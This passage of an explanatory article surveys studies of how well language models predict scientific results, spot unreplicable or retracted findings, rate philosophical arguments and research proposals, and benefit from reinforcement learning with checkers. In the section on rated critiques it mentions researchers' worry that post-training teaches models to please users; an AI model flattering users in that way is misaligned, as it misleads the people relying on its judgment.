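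The models could have memorised the abstracts, so Luo and colleagues ran several checks. They compared each passage's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program, zlib, could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict is probably memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, this check also failed to distinguish scientific papers in some models' training data from papers outside it, so it may miss text that a model has seen only once. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. Most convincingly, a small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test items, still beat the experts.

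The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the results, so they were also using the background and methods. But this doesn't require them to read as a person does. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order did as well on BrainBench as models trained on text in the normal order, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners.

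BrainBench counts the published result as the right answer, whether or not it would replicate. A model can predict a result produced by bias more easily than one produced by chance. If neuroscientists are more likely to publish results that fit a popular theory, a model that has learned the theory will score well even if the theory is wrong. The senior author, Bradley Love, told Neuroscience News in *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* that the models' success suggests much of science follows existing patterns instead of being truly novel. Some of those patterns are facts about the brain, but others may be habits of neuroscientists, and BrainBench scores don't show which kind a model has learned.

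### Judging findings already in the literature

Predicting whether findings will replicate is a more direct test of whether a system can tell sound findings from unsound ones. Researchers often score these predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

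The Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, ran a three-round public contest to predict whether research findings would replicate. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, and train their systems on the outcomes of earlier replications. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives the scores.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the claims rated highest | Replication rate of the claims rated lowest |
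|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | about 4 points above the lowest | not given separately |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The last two columns compare the top and bottom fifths of each team's ratings. The second-round systems had clearly learned something, perhaps because the teams could train them on the first round's outcomes. The third round used health claims from a different replication project, and the systems were often overconfident about them. The predictions were of limited use even in the second round. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives a median accuracy of 63%, and in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* the organisers wrote that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be practical for assessing research.

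A model can spot some of a field's weaker findings without understanding the field. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates a finding's chance of replicating from its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. It estimates that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has only a one-in-four chance of replicating. So papers often contain evidence that their findings are weak, and the false algebra in Krestnikov's experiments mostly lacked such evidence. A model that learned what p-values and sample sizes imply about replication could discount many weak findings even if their authors did not.

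A system designed to predict what experts think of a finding can still fail to predict whether the finding will replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems commissioned by SCORE as designed to predict experts' assessments. The systems' scores modestly matched the experts' judgments but failed to separate findings that replicated from those that did not. The experts did much better. In *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science reports that two methods of collecting human predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time. A system that closely matched those people should also have had some success, so the three systems evidently missed whatever made the experts accurate.

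Other researchers have used language models to simulate a study's participants and checked whether the original effect reappeared. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried this on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. Their best model, Mistral 7B, had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. If replicable studies are the positive cases, calling every study replicable would score 78%. If non-replicable studies are the positive cases, calling every study non-replicable would score 53%. With so few studies, this is weak evidence that the method works.

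Models also often fail to recognize retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, without web access. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of them as not retracted, compared with 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reasons.

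The models seldom made the opposite mistake. For 34,070 unretracted articles, they made only 28 false claims of retraction based on titles and abstracts, and 55 based on the full text. A model's claim that an article has been retracted is therefore worth checking, but its claim that an article still stands is weak evidence. Models probably miss retractions because a retraction notice is one short document, while the original paper and the articles citing it contain far more text. More capable models may remember more retractions, and any model with web access can look them up. But Thelwall tested whether models remember retractions, not whether they can find the flaws that led to them, and the false claims of retraction did not seem to come from mistakes in the articles.

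### Predicting experiments before their results appear

A model that has learned only the biases of a literature should predict poorly when researchers report their results whatever they are. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, makes selective reporting harder. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They had it simulate how different people would respond to each version of a survey, then calculated the predicted effects from its answers. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for studies that had not been published. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

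A correlation measures how well a model ranks effects but not how accurately it predicts their size. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the later version of the study in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The original findings in SCORE were exaggerated by a similar factor, so GPT-4 may have learned the exaggeration from published research. But simulated people may respond more strongly than real ones for other reasons. GPT-4's predictions combined with people's were more accurate than either alone.

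Newer models can predict effect sizes directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and compared their forecasts with results that first appeared after the models' training cutoffs. The most recent test covered 862 questions from 21 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which would be about 4 millimetres if the outcome were men's height. Many of the effects were small, which made a low error easier to achieve. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 39% lower than the error from predicting that average.

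Vivalt also estimated how far the forecasts were from the true effects rather than the reported ones. A reported effect includes chance error, and the study's standard error gives the expected size of that error. Subtracting the squared standard errors lowered GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145 on the questions where this was possible, so nearly two-fifths of its apparent error was probably noise in the experiments. This correction doesn't remove bias from how a study was designed or reported.

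The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of results fell within ranges meant to contain 80%. Leaked results are unlikely to explain the accuracy of the forecasts, because the models had no web access and still beat the simple average after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had forecast best. But the sample may favour easy predictions. It includes only studies with detailed plans, and only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions Vivalt drew from those plans were in the full analysis. Most of the others were excluded because the papers reported no matching result.

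AI research allows a test that doesn't depend on publication. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran each one and recorded how the program's score changed. Half of the proposals were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new scores from the code and a description of the change. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in outcomes. The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 13% of the variation. The models may have predicted some of the directions correctly by recognising which changes were meant to worsen the score.

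Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimated large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will underestimate the cases that turn out to be extreme. Someone choosing which experiments to run needs to know instead how much a score changes for a given prediction. Dividing the 49% by the slope of the researchers' fitted line, 0.61, gives about 0.8, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the score changed by about 0.8 on average. By this measure, its predictions were somewhat too large.

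The economics and survey results are good evidence that models trained partly on an unreliable literature can predict new measurements better than simple rules, and sometimes as well as people. They don't show that the models learned to do this from the literature, because none of the studies compared models trained with and without the journals. GPT-4 also learned from novels, news and forum arguments, which contain a great deal about how people behave and aren't selected for statistical significance, so the models' good predictions may come partly from such text. There is weaker evidence that models can identify which published findings are wrong, an ability needed to remove weak papers before training. The contest systems improved after their developers received more replication outcomes to train on, but no such outcomes exist in a field whose questions can't be settled by experiment.

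## Judging arguments in philosophy and decision theory

No experiment can check whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, so researchers test models' philosophical reasoning by having them judge individual arguments. They then compare the models' verdicts with those of people who know the field.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) hold in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Few big debates in philosophy have ended, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments matter. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Bob replies that the theory fails if the universe contains infinite wellbeing, because then no act can increase the total. His objection is fair, but it would be almost irrelevant if Alice had limited the theory to finite cases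 from the start. Raters need to see what an objection is replying to, so each item in the dataset pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of it.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers, following David Hume, think that purely descriptive premises can never establish a moral conclusion. One text in the dataset claims to do exactly that, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

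1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look descriptive. The first is about what someone believes, and the second about whether her beliefs are true.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The word is there, but the objection fails because the premise only describes what is in Aunt Dahlia's mind. It could be true even if nobody ever ought to do anything, just as "Tom believes in ghosts" can be true in a world without ghosts. Three expert raters gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1.

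Another critique concerns the second premise. The argument works only if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes" includes her moral beliefs. The premise then implies that whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the failing critique 0.9. The model wrote in its assessment that the first premise describes a belief, which is why the critique fails, but then called the premise a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but also as a fairly typical one, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. Putting worked examples in the prompt prevented some of these mistakes but not all.

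A model could easily learn this mistake from the written record. When someone claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", critics usually reply that one of the premises contains a hidden "ought", and they are usually right. That reply is correct in this case too, but about the other premise. A model that had learned only that this kind of reply tends to succeed would approve of both critiques.

### From a verdict to a score

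The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality measures how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength measures how far it refutes them. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes.

For example, suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X completely would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only halves the probability of X has a strength of 0.5, and multiplying centrality by strength gives 1/6. Calculating the effect directly gives the same result, since the probability of Z falls by one sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

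Four other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. The overall mark starts as centrality multiplied by strength, and the rater then adjusts it for things like insight and errors.

Appeals to authority get no credit for strength. If a text defends dualism, a critique that says only that most philosophers reject dualism scores 0, even if most do. Knowing which views are popular should therefore help a model very little, and that is the main thing pretraining would teach it about a divided field.

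Cooper and colleagues first scored models on pairs of critiques of the same text. If a human rater gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.3, a model that ranked them the other way round received a loss of 0.6, and one that rated them equal received a loss of 0.3. GPT-5 had the lowest average loss of 42 models, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random marks. Two of the smallest models did no better than random.

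The researchers had worried that post-training might worsen models' judgment by teaching them to please users or avoid questioning accepted ideas. But models with greater general ability mostly ranked higher, although letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference.

The dataset has since grown to 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques, under the name LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is now 100 times the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average marks. Marking every critique 0.2 too high would not change a model's score, because correlation ignores uniform leniency. This matters because the models of 2025 were poor at matching the experts' absolute marks. Only a few of the best had a lower squared error than a rule that gave every critique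 the dataset's average mark of just over 0.3.

### Do the raters agree?

Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The dataset contains 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the critiques have only one rating. LMCA therefore largely measures how closely a model matches one person's judgment, and its value depends on whether other experts would have given similar ratings.

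The 2025 paper compares Cooper's first ratings of the critiques with those of three colleagues and of GPT-5. The figures below are average differences on a scale from 0 to 1, with half the weight on the overall mark.

| Second rater | Critiques rated by both | Colleague's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
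| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The colleagues' judgments were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but not by much. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance on the dataset as it then stood, and planned to add harder arguments.

They also had four to six people rate a random set of 52 critiques independently, then discuss their disagreements for seven or eight hours. Before the discussion, the raters' marks differed from the eventual group average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, while GPT-5's marks differed by 0.17. This comparison slightly favours the people, since each person's own marks are part of the average. The raters had instructions to change a mark only for reasons to do with the argument itself, but colleagues who talk for that long may also converge for other reasons.

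Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion resolved all but three of them. One of the three concerned a text which argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. How convincing people find the comparison depends on their intuitions about freedom, which also divide them over the conclusion. Rating arguments reduces the influence of raters' own views but doesn't remove it.

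In another case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This is the paper's best evidence that raters weren't simply scoring critiques higher when they agreed with the conclusion, though it is only one case.

A shared outlook among the raters would be harder to detect. Four of the six wrote the paper together, and most of them work on the same few subjects. If they all found a certain style of argument more convincing than other philosophers do, the agreement figures would look just as good. By the formula for correlated judges, six raters whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would be worth fewer than two independent raters. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Having philosophers from rival schools rate the same critiques would be a good test, and a fairly quick one,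 since rating a short critique takes five to fifteen minutes.

Writing style is another problem. Models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version, and a disproportionate number of those were weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising who wrote a critique, as the researchers themselves suspect. Surface features similarly separate true from false answers on TruthfulQA. The raters didn't see who had written each critique, but they could often tell, so a low opinion of AI-written text may have influenced some of their marks.

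The researchers had models write many critiques and kept some of those on which their best model judges disagreed. This precaution should make at least part of the dataset hard to judge from style alone. LMCA rankings also match general ability, which is mildly reassuring, but more capable models are presumably better at recognising style too.

### Definite answers in a disputed field

Some questions in philosophy have answers that nobody disputes, but philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about Newcomb's problem. In it, a predictor who is almost always right has set out a clear box and a closed box, and you can take either the closed box or both. The clear box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both.

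Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only the closed box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The theory therefore recommends one box when

p > 0.5005.

At 99% accuracy, the two values are $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can cause. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking just the closed one, however accurate the predictor is.

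Which theory is right is a conceptual question, but supporters of both can work out what each theory recommends at an accuracy of 99%, and they will agree on the answer. Other questions have definite answers whichever theory one accepts. For example, two exact copies of a program will make the same choice if they receive the same input and neither uses randomness.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) contains 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked every one. A separate set of 130 questions measures which approach a model favours. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions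 correctly.

So a literature divided over which theory is right hasn't prevented models from reasoning accurately about the problems it discusses. Similarly, the small transformers that learned equations from reliable and unreliable authors worked out both the true and the false answer. But nearly perfect marks on DTBench are very weak evidence of whether a model can weigh one theory against another.

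A third test, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), needs no answer key because it measures whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 that fish are conscious, and a fresh copy of it gives 0.4 that fish are conscious and suffer when hooked. Two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone, so at least one of the answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows whether fish are conscious. A model wrote nearly 14,000 such checks, of 18 types, and the researchers approved 567 by hand for scoring.

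Inconsistency is good evidence of bad reasoning, but passing a consistency check is only weak evidence that a model reasons well. A committed physicalist and a committed dualist could both get full marks. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also pass the check in the fish example. False rules can also be perfectly consistent, as in Krestnikov's mathematics texts, where their consistency made them hard for a model to reject.

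### The index and its scores

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three tests. Cooper and colleagues built it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in collaboration with Anthropic. LMCA counts for 60% of the score, and ACCoRD and DTBench for 20% each. Random guessing would score 0.

The researchers estimate that the best possible LMCA score is about 85, because the human marks contain noise that no model could predict. The ceiling for the whole index is then

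0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on LMCA, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the benchmark's ceiling around August 2027.

This steady rise is evidence that a model trained on a confused literature can do more than reproduce the confusion. If models only repeated the mix of good and bad arguments in their sources, it would be hard to explain why newer ones agree more and more closely with careful raters. But the index doesn't show where the improvement came from. Models could have learned to spot bad inferences by training on philosophy or on mathematics and law, or in post-training, and nobody has compared models trained with and without the philosophical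 literature.

A high score would also mean less as models approach the ceiling. Up to that point, a model that agrees more with the experts is probably reasoning better. But if a model ever judged arguments better than the raters do, its disagreements with them would count as errors and lower its score.

### Counterexamples to definitions

In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad and wants it back. Philosophers still test definitions with counterexamples, and in *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a definition, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. The 20 concepts included friend, game, expert and lying.

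The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced in early rounds. On average they accepted 32% as valid. Opus 4.5 judged the same counterexamples and accepted 60%.

The five people gave 300 verdicts, and Opus disagreed with 108 of them. In 96 of those cases, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person had rejected. Most of the disagreements were unavoidable because Opus was more lenient. It accepted the counterexample in 60% of cases and the people did in 32%, so they had to disagree on at least 28% of the verdicts, or 84 of the 300, even if they ranked the counterexamples in the same order.

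A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for such differences by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

On average, Opus agreed with an individual person 64% of the time. Two judges who accepted 60% and 32% at random would agree on 0.60 × 0.32 + 0.40 × 0.68, or about 46%, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.33. The average κ for two people was about 0.27, and for one pair it was only 0.10. By this measure, Opus agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but this is not a demanding standard because their own agreement was weak.

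The main difference was that Opus approved arguments too easily. A correlation with expert marks can't detect this kind of fault, so a model could do well on LMCA and still approve far too many arguments. Anyone using a model to screen objections would need to check how many it accepts as well as how it ranks them.

In one of the easy cases, everyone accepted that a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing is a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. Another definition implied that children's make-believe without fixed rules isn't a game. Opus judged this to be a mistake, partly because psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. Four of the five people thought the definition was right, and the fifth found Opus's view plausible. The appeal to psychologists would have earned no credit under the LMCA rubric.

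The definitions didn't improve much over repeated rounds of revision. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed three models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, and because Opus was lenient, the share that were valid was probably even lower. The flat accuracy ratings suggest that this drop didn't happen because the definitions were running out of flaws. Many repairs answered mistaken objections, and models often responded to valid ones by adding exceptions to a list.

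Drucker and Mahowald note that philosophers' definitions do improve over long periods of work, but they didn't have people play the same game for comparison. The mixed chains also used models that were already dated in 2026, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The results are better evidence of the difference between judging arguments and improving a theory than of what the best current models can do.

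### Choosing between research proposals

Research on AI safety raises conceptual questions too, since much of it concerns the risks of systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for such research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one.

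When one researcher preferred a proposal to another written for the same prompt, a second researcher initially shared that preference 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. When a researcher reported strong confidence in a revised judgment, researchers from outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a score gap of at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. A more common measure, which requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

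How good the labels are depends on why the researchers agree. If two judges each choose the better proposal with probability q and err independently, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% then corresponds to a q of about 0.87. On that assumption the labels are fairly reliable, and a model that always chose the better proposal would match them 87% of the time. But the formula also gives 77% when q is 0.13, so agreement alone doesn't show whether the judges are good or bad. The researchers may also share errors, such as favoring fashionable techniques.

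They also worked quickly, with 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

Models scored between about 41% and 60% on TASTE. Fable 5 scored highest, improving from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index the same month, scored near chance. Judging whether an objection refutes a text and judging whether a project is worth doing may be different skills, but TASTE is too small to settle that.

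Baig and colleagues found two tendencies that account for some of the failures. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. Fit to the prompt seemed to drive 42% of their explanations for pairs written for the same prompt, compared with 5% for pairs from different prompts. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts, which suggests it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

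Models do much better at research decisions when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The models were compared with the best attempt on each problem by a group of 24 human experts. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments to reach the same score. In TasteVal, a model can learn from the results of a bad idea, but a model reading two proposals in TASTE gets no such feedback. The tests also differ in other ways, since TasteVal supplies the problem and TASTE is partly about which problem to choose.

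## Reasoning trained on checkable problems and used where nothing can be checked

A model can also learn from its own attempts at problems instead of from what people have written. This requires problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. If models pick up general habits of good reasoning this way, they could apply those habits to subjects with a poor written record. That depends on whether the habits carry over, and on what can replace the checking program in fields where answers can't be checked.

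### How a checker trains a model

The model first writes several different solutions to the same problem. A checker then compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each program on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain, a common algorithm called GRPO compares each solution with the others in its group:

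advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one of four solutions is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right solution slightly more likely and those of the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so it can improve only on problems it solves some of the time.

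The checker tests only the result, not the reasoning. But a useful habit, such as checking a calculation, appears more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, so training reinforces it over thousands of problems. A useless habit appears about equally often in both, so training's effects on it roughly cancel out.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Most had not improved as much in other subjects, though models trained by reinforcement learning did better than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

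These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and another learned only from rewards for right answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
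|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

About two-thirds of the second model's gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The original model may have scored so low partly because it didn't answer in the required format. The average gain on the other three tests, which covered science, programming and medicine, was 9.5 points, and the gain in medicine was only 2.6.

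*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how much answer format can affect test scores. Before training, its model scored 13% on one mathematics test, largely because it did not follow the answer template. After training, it scored 65%. On an easier test, where the model already used the right format before training, reinforcement learning raised the score from 83% to 88%, while imitation did not improve it.

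The gains from training on checkable problems may not depend on the checker. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, with rewards from a checker. Another answered ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The mathematics training raised accuracy on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems involved almost no programming. But the chat training raised it to 82.3%, and led to nearly the same score as the mathematics training on a standard mathematics test (79.2%, against 79.8%). Both kinds of training may mainly have drawn out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

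The two copies differed much more in open-ended conversation. A judge model preferred the original model's replies to those of a reference model 4% of the time. That share rose to 30% after mathematics training and 61% after chat training. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from a wider range of subjects, also reached only 30%. These figures measure the judge's preferences, so they are weak evidence of whether the arguments in the replies are sound.

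Some kinds of reasoning may transfer better than others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) cites evidence that models can carry over general strategies such as combining steps and working through cases. In its own experiments, models solved equations about functions that transform strings of letters. Training on reversible functions, where each output comes from only one input, improved performance on unfamiliar problems with several solutions. Philosophers also work through cases, so this transfer could help with philosophical arguments, but the study tested only problems with definite answers.

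### Does "thinking" help with philosophy?

Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Cooper and colleagues used their dataset of rated critiques to compare ten pairs of models, each pair with and without thinking. Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was 0.015, which is smaller than the margins of error of around 0.02. For comparison, random marks gave an error of 0.173. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

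The comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation. The models wrote out some reasoning in both conditions, so the test measured the benefit of the thinking mode over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Six of the pairs were the same model with a setting changed, so if training on mathematics had improved that model's judgment, both versions could have benefited. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also had a lower error than GPT-4.1, which came out the same month (0.094 against 0.127). The two models may differ in other ways, but the gap is some evidence that the benefits of such training transfer.

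Results from later models don't show whether training on mathematics made their reasoning better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that reasoning before giving a mark cut Claude Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B from 0.108 to 0.100, but the comparison was with giving a mark without any written reasoning. The rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index don't answer the question either, because Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort. A more direct test would be to have the three versions of Qwen3-14B mark the same critiques.

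### Random rewards that seemed to work

A model's score can rise after reinforcement learning even if the rewards are meaningless. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

The main objection is that this result depended on one family of models, Qwen. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen had probably seen the test during pretraining. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each problem, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards led Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

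Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the format of the prompt can substantially change Qwen's score before training, which affects how large any gain appears. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. So a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, and random updates can reinforce some of it, without any information about which answers are right.

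The same could happen with philosophy. If a model judged arguments better after reinforcement learning, researchers would need to compare it with a copy trained on random rewards before concluding that it had learned anything from the rewards.

### When errors in the reward cancel out

Real checkers also make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Suppose that a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, at random. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so the difference is

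J = 1 − a − b.

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, right answers get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.6 instead of the 1 a perfect checker would give, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

Models can therefore tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared to 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how widely the results apply.

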